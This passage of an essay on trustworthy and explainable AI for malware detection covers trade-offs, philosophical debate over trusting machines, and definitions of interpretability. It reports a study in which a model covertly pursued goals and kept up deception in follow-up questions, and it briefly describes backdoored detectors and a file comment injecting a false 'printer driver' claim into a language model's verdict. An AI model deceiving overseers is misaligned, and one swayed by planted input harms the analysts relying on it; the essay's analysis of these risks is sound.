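*SoK* notes that researchers often use a model's simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability, which makes a trade-off with accuracy easy to calculate but leaves out the people reading the explanation. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) instead measured explainability by asking people about models for public policy. It found no direct trade-off with accuracy, and the interpretable models were no easier to explain than the others. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour,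 2024) argues more generally that a formal trade-off between two measures does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. For example, a larger decision tree might catch more malware without making the analyst's work harder, if each alarm still depends on only four or five questions.

### The Pareto front and a choice between two detectors

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable systems that no other achievable system dominates. Until a system reaches the front, its developer can improve at least one property without making any other worse. After that, improving one property means making another worse.

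This distinction may reconcile the findings about gradients. An ordinary image model seems to be behind the front for robustness and clear gradients, so moderate adversarial training can improve both. Beyond the point where gradients are clearest, more robustness makes them less clear. Whether two properties trade off can therefore depend on where a system starts, and a vendor who blames poor explanations on the need for security should have to show that its product is on the front.

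Suppose a buyer is choosing between two malware detectors. Detector A scores 60 out of 100 on robustness to attack and 85 on explanation quality, while Detector B scores 75 and 70. Neither is better on both properties, so the buyer needs a rule for combining the scores. A third detector with scores of 55 and 65 would be easy to reject without such a rule, because both A and B beat it on each property.

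| Rule | Detector A | Detector B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 72.5 | 72.5 | Tie |
| 0.6 for robustness, 0.4 for explanation | 70 | 73 | B |
| 0.4 for robustness, 0.6 for explanation | 75 | 72 | A |
| Worst score | 60 | 70 | B |

If *w* is the weight on robustness, A's total is 85 − 25*w* and B's is 70 + 5*w*. B scores higher when *w* is above one half, but the scores don't determine *w*. Vassilev and colleagues accept that in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off, and leave organisations to set priorities for each use. They recommend that researchers measure all the properties of a new defence together and plot them against the Pareto front. They admit that this testing takes more resources, and that a defence which is better on one property and worse on another cannot simply count as an improvement.

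The worst-score rule needs no weights and has some support from NIST, whose framework describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. But the rule assumes that a score of 60 for robustness is as bad as a score of 60 for explanation, which is hard to justify when the two scores come from unrelated tests.

Weighted totals also depend on how testers set the scales. If testers switch to a stronger attack that halves both robustness scores, A gets 30 and B gets 37.5. B's robustness score is still 25% higher than A's. With equal weights, however, A's total is now 57.5 and B's is 53.75, so the two no longer tie and A ranks higher even though it is easier to attack.

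A more basic problem is that a weighted total lets good explanations make up for poor robustness. Suppose the original robustness score is the percentage of disguised malware that a detector catches. If attackers disguise all 100 malicious files that arrive in a day, A misses 40 and B misses 25. A's better explanations help the analyst only with files that raise an alarm, so they cannot make up for the extra misses. An organisation that mainly wants to keep malware out could instead set a minimum robustness score, say 70, and compare explanations only among the detectors that reach it. It would then choose B without having to decide how many points of explanation a missed file is worth.

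## Whether a machine can be trustworthy

The European guidelines, NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC vocabulary all assume that a machine can be trustworthy. Several philosophers consider this a category mistake. They accept that a malware detector can work very well, but deny that it is the kind of thing that can deserve trust.

### The argument from betrayal

The objection starts from a difference between trusting and relying. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces it partly to the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". People who find a lift out of order feel disappointed. Someone whose friend gives away a secret feels betrayed. The argument has three premises:

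1. Trust differs from reliance because a person who trusts can suffer betrayal, while a person who merely relies can only suffer disappointment.
2. Only something with goodwill, commitments or moral responsibility can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have none of these.

It follows that people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that the argument also rules out calling a system *un*trustworthy.

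Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that a person who trusts someone to do something has confidence in them, believes they are competent, is vulnerable to what they do, could be betrayed by them, and expects them to act from a suitable motive. In his view, AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not those of betrayal and motive. Acting from goodwill requires the trusted party to care that someone is counting on it, and acting from a sense of obligation requires it to be an appropriate target of blame. Ryan holds that present-day AI neither cares about anything nor bears moral responsibility.

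On "rational" accounts of trust, trusting someone just means predicting that they will do what is needed, with no motive required, so AI can easily qualify. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour accurately, but they would hardly call him trustworthy.

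Ryan also worries that calling an AI system trustworthy may lead people to blame the system when it fails and overlook the company that built it.

In an article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, called the group's central idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, though he still considered the group's guidelines the best in the world. According to Freiman, he added that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy government or corporation behave unethically more effectively. For example, a government could use an excellent malware detector to find and delete the encryption tools that journalists install, and tests of the detector's accuracy and robustness would not reveal this misuse.

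### Trust without betrayal or goodwill

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, question whether betrayal separates trust from reliance in a way that excludes machines. In a case they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he owes them nothing, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't. Kelp and Simion conclude that trust involves an expectation about what someone should do, while reliance needs only a prediction of what they will do. People also have expectations about what machines should do, for example, that a malware detector should detect malware.

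This shows that standards apply to machines, but not that machines can betray anyone. A broken thermometer fails to do what it should, but it makes no sense to resent it. Kelp and Simion's second reply is that people often say they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's old one. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, all these people are mistaken, and the theory has to explain why. Ryan could answer that they are speaking loosely. Zanotti and colleagues note that people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, so the way people talk gives little support to either side.

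Kelp and Simion also reject the requirement of goodwill. They hold that something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that a thing can have obligations because it has a function. A heart should pump blood because pumping blood is its function. A detector is trustworthy at catching malware if it tends to catch malware when working normally in normal conditions.

Critics of this account object that if the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, it could perform that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. By the same reasoning, ransomware may be entirely trustworthy at encrypting its victims' files. This is coherent, but a buyer learns nothing from the word "trustworthy"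 until someone specifies the function. The account's reference to "normal conditions" is also a problem for security, because attackers usually try to create abnormal ones.

Zanotti and colleagues accept that trust between people may need goodwill, but propose a separate notion of trust for AI. Both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, and both give people some assurance when they are vulnerable. The extra element might be goodwill or a moral obligation in trust between people, while for AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

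Zanotti and colleagues conclude that reliability is not enough to make a system trustworthy. Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems match or beat doctors in tests, but some perform much worse on dark skin. This example supports a weaker conclusion, because a system that fails on patients with dark skin is unreliable for them. Their questions about who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and how far doctors should defer to the software, are better evidence that trustworthiness requires more than reliability.

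Zanotti and colleagues argue against keeping the word "reliance" and adding the ethical requirements to it. They say this would blur the ordinary meaning of reliance, and that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. The second reason is weak, because a skydiver who relies on a parachute is both at risk and vulnerable.

### Trust as a contract or a degree of reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) avoids the question of goodwill by defining trust relative to a "contract", a description of the behaviour the user expects, which the model doesn't have to promise. A user trusts the model if the user believes it will behave as the contract describes and accepts being vulnerable if it doesn't. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can behave as described.

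A detector might meet the contract "catch 98% of malware like last year's" but not "catch 98% of malware whose authors have studied this detector". People who disagree about whether it is trustworthy may both be right if they have different contracts in mind.

The definition also separates warranted trust from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose someone secretly replaced the detector with a much worse one that gave equally impressive explanations. If the analyst trusted the replacement just as much, that trust probably came from the explanations, and an attacker could exploit it. Defenders of the category-mistake argument can still say that "contract" is a metaphor and that the definition describes well-informed reliance. Even so, the definition gives a buyer something to test.

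In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) defines trust in terms of reliance. He argues that people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Efficient reliance takes no more time and effort than necessary. Calibrated reliance is based on what the system can actually do.

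Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But before each decision Bob studies its documentation and asks for second opinions, and he has had an engineer build him a tool for inspecting the system. His colleagues check far less. On Ferrario's account, they trust the system more than Bob does. In this view, trust rises as people monitor a system less and become more confident that it will succeed, and anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree.

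On this account, researchers can measure trust without asking whether a machine has feelings. They could record how many of a detector's verdicts a malware analyst checks and how long she spends on each. The account works less well as a guide to how much she *should* check. A long good record is a reason to check less when errors are accidental, but a detector with a backdoor can have a perfect record until the day an attacker uses the trigger, so the analyst checks less while the danger remains the same. Ferrario's calibration requirement covers this case in principle, since he counts robustness among a system's real capabilities, but watching the detector at work won't reveal the backdoor.

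### Trusting the people behind the machine

Another response is to accept the category-mistake argument and interpret trust in a machine as trust in the people responsible for it. Freiman describes a view on which "I trust this bridge" really means "I trust the people who built and maintain it". Ryan agrees that one can trust a company. In his example, eBay's users rely on the website to work but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

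This suits security in one respect, because the vendor of a malware detector can betray its customers by selling the files they upload, concealing a breach or planting a backdoor. Such betrayals need not affect the detector's accuracy. But an honest vendor's detector may still be easy to fool. Customers therefore need to know about both the vendor's conduct and the detector's resistance to attack, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

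Kelp and Simion raise a related problem for trusting a whole network of people and machines. Every person could have goodwill and every machine could be reliable, yet the network as a whole could still treat some group unjustly. Schneider's committee similarly warned that combining trustworthy components may not produce a trustworthy system.

Ryan wants to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman sympathises with the criticism but expects the term to survive because policymakers, engineers and investors already use it, and the United States, China and the European Union have built policy or legislation on it. Philosophers cannot make so large a community adopt their usage, and he thinks correcting everyone would waste their limited resources. He would rather philosophers studied who has power over AI and what people's distrust of it reveals.

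Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, offer a different explanation for the lack of an agreed definition. Their paper grew out of discussions among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University. They argue that "trust" is a boundary object, something that several groups share but each interprets in its own way, and they identify four worldviews behind the interpretations:

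- The *technocratic* worldview treats trust as a matter of measurement. Someone who holds it would probably ask for the detector's error rates.
- The *relational* worldview treats trust as a matter of agency and a social contract. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), Joubin sees trust as something that develops between the user and the AI application, not as a property of the machine. On this view, one might study how analysts and the detector work together.
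- The *critical* worldview sets trust against power. It would prompt questions about who chose the detector and whose files it reads.
- The *pragmatic* worldview treats trust as everyday verification. An analyst who holds it might simply open a few flagged files and look.

The paper concludes that a framework for trustworthy AI has to be pluralistic and acknowledge that these views contradict one another. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues likewise argue that trust means different things in different disciplines, and that the numbers used to measure it do not capture these differences.

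The four worldviews explain why a standards engineer and a civil-liberties campaigner misunderstand each other. They explain less of the dispute between Ryan and Zanotti et al. Both sides agree that present AI lacks goodwill and that companies must remain responsible, and they disagree mainly about whether to keep the word "trustworthy". Pluralism also doesn't help a buyer decide what to do when a detector has excellent error rates but its owner is abusing it.

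### Does generative AI only mimic reasoning?

The premise that AI lacks goodwill, commitments and responsibility looks safe for a program that only sorts files, but it is more open to dispute for the language models that now act as agents. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) defends a version of the premise for sources of information, arguing that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what they say. He uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned she believed none of it.

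He argues that generative AI can't meet this condition because it has learned to mimic human thought from examples and doesn't understand what it produces. It therefore has no beliefs to express or misrepresent.

Pritchard says there is a general consensus that generative AI lacks genuine understanding, and cites a review by Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, for dissenting views. That review describes a field split almost evenly. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. The question was about possible models, not existing ones, but the answers don't suggest a consensus that imitating text excludes understanding it.

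Experimental evidence also suggests that a model trained only to imitate can learn to do more than imitate. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They found that the model's internal numbers encoded the state of the board. When they edited those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position, which shows that it used this representation to predict moves.

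In 2026 AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they had no human proof to copy. Even if they recombined methods from human mathematics, human mathematicians do that too, so it doesn't distinguish mimicry from reasoning. These successes make it hard to argue that the way a system learned prevents it from reasoning, though they don't prove that the systems have beliefs, let alone goodwill.

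Pritchard also argues that a model is not trying to deceive when it states a falsehood as fact, because it usually backs down when the user challenges it, whereas a deceiver would stick to the story. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models goals and opportunities to pursue them covertly, and observed models that did stick to their story. After OpenAI's o1 model had pursued a goal covertly, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

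Pritchard was discussing ordinary factual errors, and his explanation of those may still be right. Ryan could add that deceptive behaviour without moral responsibility is not betrayal. An organisation that lets an agent sort its alarms doesn't need to decide whether the agent's deception would count as betrayal. It should include the agent in its threat model if the agent may give false accounts of its own actions.

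### A parachute that nearly fails every time

Pritchard has a separate argument that doesn't depend on beliefs or goodwill. He claims that generative AI is not trustworthy even if people treat it as a mere object, because trustworthiness requires *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone hanging from a penthouse balcony is not safe from a fatal fall, even if they never let go, because they could easily have fallen.

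Safety in this sense differs from reliability, which Pritchard defines as a high probability of success. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable by his definition, but he thinks nobody should trust it. By the same reasoning, he holds that a belief that could easily have been false isn't knowledge, even if it is true and its source is usually right.

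Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the parachute. It usually gives accurate answers, but it sometimes invents facts and sources, and a tiny change to an image can turn a correct description into a wildly wrong one. He concludes that a person who believes something only because an AI said so doesn't know it. But he allows that people can gain knowledge with AI's help if they check its output independently. For example, proof-checking software verified some of the mathematical proofs of 2026, so mathematicians can accept those results without trusting the AI that found them.

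The parachute is an imperfect example. With a 1% failure rate, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 jumps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so its low reliability alone is reason enough to refuse it. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make the outcome safe, not because the main one is unreliable. But an independent reserve also makes total failure far less likely, which explains carrying one equally well.

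A better test case is a parachute that has opened on a million jumps, but each time with only one thread left holding. An engineer would still ground it, because a slightly heavier jumper or a slightly colder day might break the thread. The record covers only the conditions of past jumps, while the near-failures suggest that a small change in those conditions could make the parachute fail. This is the part of Pritchard's argument that is valuable for security, because attackers change the conditions on purpose.

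It also extends the argument beyond generative AI. Pritchard cites Su and colleagues (2019) on the effect of tiny changes to images, but they attacked image classifiers, not generative models. Adversarial examples that fool malware detectors likewise show that a correct verdict could easily have been wrong.

### When an opponent picks the occasion

Suppose a parachute fails only on very humid days, which make up 1% of the year. A skydiver who jumps on a random day faces a 1% risk, but if an enemy chooses the day, the risk is 100%. The parachute and its failure rate over the year are the same in both cases.

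A malware author has the same advantage. If a detector misses 1% of disguised files, and each new disguise has an independent chance of getting through, an author who tries 100 disguises has a 63% chance that at least one works. With 300, the chance is about 95%. If the author tests them in private on a stolen copy of the model, the first file the organisation receives may be one that its detector is almost certain to miss. The 99% detection rate, measured on files the testers chose, doesn't give the chance of catching that file.

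Pritchard's standard for what could "easily" happen is too strict for security. He judges it by how little would have to be different. For example, he says that a person who knows only the odds doesn't know that their lottery ticket has lost, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. A typical encryption key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities and can be written as 32 characters. For a wrong guess to have been right, the attacker would only have had to type a different 32 characters. By Pritchard's standard, the encryption could therefore easily fail, and nobody should trust any encryption.

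A small change to the input can cause both an encryption key and a malware detector to fail. Cryptographers still trust the key because an attacker has no practical way to find the right characters. For a detector, finding the change often takes fewer than 1,000 queries. A defender therefore needs to consider how much time, money, skill and access an attacker needs to cause a failure.

On this reading, a system is safe in Pritchard's sense if the attackers it is likely to face cannot make it fail with the resources they would be willing to use. This definition again involves a probability, but it is the attacker's chance of success with the best available method rather than the failure rate on ordinary inputs. Judging a system safe therefore requires knowing the best method, and someone may discover one that needs fewer resources at any time.

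### Reliable for this purpose, against this attacker

If security engineers took Ryan's advice and stopped calling detectors trustworthy, they could instead call a detector reliable for a stated purpose against a stated attacker. For example, a vendor might claim that its detector catches 95% of malicious Windows programs written by attackers who can submit 1,000 files and see the verdicts but have no access to the model or its training data. The claim is narrow, but a buyer can test it and a competitor can refute it without deciding whether software has goodwill.

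Computer security would lose little of its vocabulary, because its definitions of a trustworthy component concern failure and evidence and have never required good intentions. But calling a detector "reliable" doesn't imply that anyone has evidence of its reliability, so the vendor should also state who tested it, how and when.

The replacement would leave out privacy, fairness and the vendor's conduct. A contract can cover these, for example by limiting what the vendor may do with customers' files and requiring it to report breaches promptly. People and companies make these promises, and they can be blamed for breaking them.

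Goodwill is harder to replace in situations that nobody foresaw. People who trust a doctor or a friend don't list every emergency in advance, because they expect the other person to notice what matters and act on it. A claim about a stated attacker doesn't cover one that nobody thought to state. If malware authors invent a new method, a detector may still meet its specification while letting their files through. The customer then depends on the vendor's engineers to notice and fix a problem that the contract never mentioned.

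## What "explainable" means in security

"Explainable" must be defined as carefully as "trustworthy". When a company calls its malware detector explainable, it could mean that the company publishes information about the detector, that analysts can follow the detector's rule themselves, or that a second program displays a reason beside each alarm. The displayed reason may be wrong, and it can still be more convincing than a correct one.

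### Five overlapping terms

NIST's 2023 framework distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the questions they can be used to answer. Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs, including "what happened" in the system. Explainability concerns the mechanisms behind the system's operation, or "how" it reached a decision. Interpretability concerns what the system's output means given its purpose, including "why" it reached a decision and what that decision means to the user.

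For the unsigned file that the toy detector scored at 90, a log entry with the score and the alarm threshold of 50 provides transparency, and the detector's formula provides explainability. Interpretability requires a statement such as "this program hides its code until it runs and then writes into another program's memory, as malware often does".

Two years earlier, NIST (2021) had defined the same words differently in a draft taxonomy of AI risk. Transparency meant that the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability meant that people could easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability meant that they could use the output to make a meaningful decision. The log entry might not be transparent under this older definition, since an auditor could learn little about compliance from it.

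Many machine-learning researchers also distinguish interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, from explainable ones, which are opaque but come with a post-hoc explanation. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, a review of security research, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) hold that an opaque model cannot strictly be interpretable, but they found security papers that call opaque models interpretable. The distinction is useful to a buyer because it separates detectors that people can understand directly from those they can understand only through explanations generated by another program.

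The other two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, describe the explanation rather than the system. The table gives each of the five terms one meaning.

| Term | What it describes | Example from the toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much information about the system people can get | The vendor publishes the alarm threshold |
| Interpretability | Whether people can follow the model's own workings | An analyst can calculate the score by hand |
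| Explainability | Whether people get an account of an output, from the model or a separate method | LIME's scores appear beside the alarm |
| Faithfulness | How accurately the account describes what the output depended on | LIME's surrogate gives 88 where the detector gives 90 |
| Plausibility | How convincing the account looks | The analyst expects memory-writing to matter most, and it has the highest score |

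### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, accept that some AI systems may not need explanations. They propose four principles for those that do:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
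- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced an output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can satisfy the first principle even if it is incorrect, uninformative or unintelligible, because only the other principles concern quality. "Processes" include the system's design and documentation, so a vendor could meet the first principle with a short document about its training data. A buyer who wants correct reasons for individual alarms has to request explanation accuracy explicitly.

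Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy. A detector can flag a harmless file and still give an accurate explanation of why, which would help its designer fix the detector. Explanation accuracy can also conflict with meaningfulness. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!". It omits why forecasters expect a tornado, but more detail might slow people down.

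The fourth principle covers inputs outside a system's subject and inputs too unclear to classify. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple or a badly blurred bird should report that it cannot identify a species instead of naming one. This works less well against an attacker, because a malware author can keep altering a file until the detector rates it harmless with high confidence, and a confidence threshold will not stop that file.

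### Several properties under one name

The second principle requires understanding, but people can understand a model in several ways. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, so calling a model interpretable means little without specifying which one is meant. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this with the toy detector. It is less clear whether a decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about each file qualifies. An analyst can check the 20 answers for one file in a few minutes but could never review the whole tree, which can have over a million end points (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

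*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A weighted sum of 50,000 features could have this property even though nobody could simulate it, but only if the features have recognisable meanings. Even such features can mislead. Lipton points out that a model might associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes features such as old age.

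*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear models, it is possible to prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on new data. This could reassure a vendor that retrains its detector every week, but it doesn't help an analyst with a particular alarm.

Post-hoc explanations can be useful without any of these properties. Lipton notes that people explain their decisions this way, and that the process they use to decide may differ from the one they use to explain. He also argues that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

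### Defining interpretability by its task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability broadly as the ability to explain, or present in understandable terms, to a human. They propose making this definition precise by testing what explanations help people do.

The most direct way to test an explanation is to have real users do their real task with it, such as malware analysts sorting alarms. An easier test to run has ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. The easiest uses no people and measures a stand-in for the quality of the explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such stand-ins most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. They also suggest that the explanation a task needs depends on the user's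 expertise, how much time the user has, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully state the problem they want a system to solve. This incompleteness differs from uncertainty, because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a requirement that was left out. A system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use, as with aircraft collision avoidance. Malware detection meets neither condition, because a missed malicious file can do great harm and attackers keep changing the problem.

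Under this approach, whether an explanation is good can depend on the task. An explanation that points out a suspicious detail in a file might help an analyst sort alarms faster, even if the detector ignored that detail. The same explanation would mislead a designer who wanted to know what the detector had learned.

### An explanation as a function

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and theorists who study attacks on explanations need something they can reason about mathematically. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, define a post-hoc explanation method as a function. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, Θ the set of possible models, and *E* the explanation space, the set of possible explanations. A method with full access to the model is a function

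*h*: *X* × Θ → *E*

An explanation method takes an input and a model θ, described by its parameters and structure, and returns an explanation. If the method has access only to the model's outputs, then instead of θ it takes a function *f*<sub>θ</sub> that it can query.

For the toy detector, *X* contains the eight possible combinations of features, and each member of *E* is a list of three numbers. The gradient method uses the formula to compute (60, 70, −10) for the packed, unsigned file that writes to memory. LIME gets (50, 60, −10) for the same file from queries alone. Noppel and Wressnegger call the first kind of method white-box and the second black-box. Security researchers also use these words for how much an attacker knows, and Nadeem and colleagues use them for models that people can and cannot read.

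The definition also assumes a way to measure distances between inputs and between explanations. Adding a signature to the toy file leaves its gradient unchanged, while unpacking the file changes the gradient to (60, 20, −10), a distance of 50 from the original. With these distances, researchers can define exactly when an attacker has changed an explanation a lot while barely changing the file.

The definition is precise, but it covers only explanations of single outputs by a separate method, so it leaves out models that people can read directly. It also does not require explanations to be faithful to the model, so a method that gave every feature of every file a score of zero would qualify.

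The function also doesn't take the question or the person asking it as inputs. The missing signature scored −10 under LIME and 5 under SHAP earlier because the two methods answer different questions, but the definition does not record which question a method answers. Nor can it cover a question whose answer lies outside both the file and the model. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why analysts need explanations. The first is to confirm alerts faster, and a feature attribution might help with that. The second is to repair the damage and block re-entry, for which analysts need to know how the attacker got in and moved through the network, and they can't learn that from any function of the file and the detector.

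### The user, the designer and the attacker

Nadeem and colleagues organise their review around who uses an explanation. Model users, such as analysts, want help with decisions. Model designers want to know whether the model works as intended and whether the explanations themselves are correct. Attackers want to find weaknesses.

The analyst, the designer and the malware author can all use the same attribution. Suppose LIME gives packing a score of 50 and memory-writing a score of 60 for the toy file. The analyst looks for the code that writes into another program's memory. The designer asks whether packing deserves so much weight, since some legitimate programs are packed too. The malware author sends an unpacked version, which scores 30 and raises no alarm. The analyst and the malware author both want to know what caused the alarm, so an explanation that helps one may help the other.

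Even two defenders can need different explanations from the same technique. The review describes two systems that highlight the lines of code a model flags as vulnerable. One shows developers where the vulnerability is, and the other lets the model's designers check that the model relies on the relevant code. Some malware detectors give phone users a simple warning about an app, while others give analysts technical details.

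The researchers examined more than 300 papers and selected 75 representative examples to classify. Of these, 17 did not specify whom the explanations were for, and another six assumed that the same person would design and use the model. These 23 papers make up 31% of the selection, but that figure is only a rough guide to the whole field because the 75 were not chosen at random.

Helping users was the most common aim, found in 58% of the studies, but only 14% tested explanations on users, with a median of eight participants. The review is unclear about whether the 14% refers to all the studies or only to those meant for users. The share among studies meant for users would be more informative, because a paper about stealing a model doesn't need a user study. User tests are scarce partly because analysts' time is expensive. Analysts also need time to learn to use an explanation. In one study,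 they took a full day to get used to a simple tool that plotted errors and listed the most unusual events.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a vendor is asked to explain its neural network and hands over all ten million parameters. The list describes the model exactly, but an analyst who read one number a second without a break would need 116 days to finish it. The list meets the principle of explanation accuracy but isn't meaningful to the analyst. A designer with the right software could still use it to calculate gradients or search for a backdoor, so its usefulness depends on who receives it.

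An explanation can be persuasive without giving the detector's real reason. Suppose a detector flags a file because of its creation date, having learned that most malware in the training data came from one month, but its displayed explanation is that the file writes into another program's memory. The file does do this, but that isn't why the detector flagged it. The analyst finds the suspicious code and correctly blocks the file. Next month's malware then gets through, and nobody knows why. Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones, intentionally or not. He compared this to admissions officers who cite "leadership" for decisions that were actually based on race or gender.

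**A correct explanation may not help the analyst.** Another detector flags a file because it came from a rare compiler, the program that turns source code into a working file. The explanation is faithful and easy to understand, so it meets NIST's first three principles. But the analyst still doesn't know whether the file is harmful or what to look for in it. If the task were to sort alarms, the explanation would fail Doshi-Velez and Kim's most direct test. It could still help the designer check whether the detector wrongly treats a rare compiler as a sign of malice.

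**A language model's explanation of its own verdict.** A language model can read a technical report on a file, classify the file as malicious and write a paragraph of reasons. These reasons are likely to be plausible, because language models learn from text in which people give convincing reasons. An analyst can also question every line of the paragraph. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its output, but chatbots now do so routinely.

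A written explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision. Lipton discussed an earlier system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. He cautioned that the second model's explanations might sound plausible without describing the first model's decisions. Using one model for both jobs does not remove the problem, since the computation that produces the reasons can differ from the one that produced the verdict. If the model writes its reasoning first, the verdict may depend on that text, but it may also depend on things the text omits.

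Attackers write some of the model's input, as with the agent that sorted alarms. A comment in the file that describes the program as a printer driver might change the verdict and then appear in the model's explanation as a reason for it. The analyst should check each claim in the explanation against the file. These checks can confirm the verdict but don't show what it depended on.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

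Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid these problems by building interpretable models, mainly because a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of files misdescribes it on the other 10%, and a malware author has an incentive to look for files in that 10%.

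This argument works best against surrogates, which are meant to imitate the model, and is weaker against an attribution for a single file. The toy file's SHAP scores of 30, 45 and 5 exactly measure a specific quantity based on averages, even though nobody could rebuild the detector from them. The greater danger with attributions is that people think the scores measure something else.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. According to Phillips and colleagues, she holds that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proof that no interpretable model is as accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

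An experiment by Nadeem and colleagues offers some support. They trained two models to recognise malicious network traffic from records of connections between computers. The opaque model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic) of 86.4%, and a decision tree with only nine nodes reached 83.6%. SHAP showed that the opaque model relied heavily on each connection's start time, and the researchers could see the same fault in the tree by reading it. Start times are useless for recognising future attacks, because every new connection starts later than those in the training data.

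The experiment is better evidence that small trees are easy to inspect than that they are accurate enough. Both models used the faulty feature, so their scores may be a poor guide to how either would perform on new traffic. A gap of 2.8 points can also mean many more false alarms. If a malware detector lost 2.8 points of balanced accuracy entirely through false alarms, its false-alarm rate would rise by 5.6 points, and the organisation with 99,900 harmless files a day would get about 5,600 more false alarms a day.

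Lipton challenges the general case for simple models, arguing that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match neural networks and that these features make them lose decomposability. He also warns against giving up predictive power just to satisfy a prejudice against new methods. Rudin's proposal seems most promising for malware detectors that use a modest number of meaningful features. It is hardest to apply to detectors that read raw bytes, because a single malware sample can be a sequence of billions of tokens, as Raff and colleagues note. Simple rules also raise a security concern because malware authors can read them too, as with the published detector.

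### Krishnan's doubt

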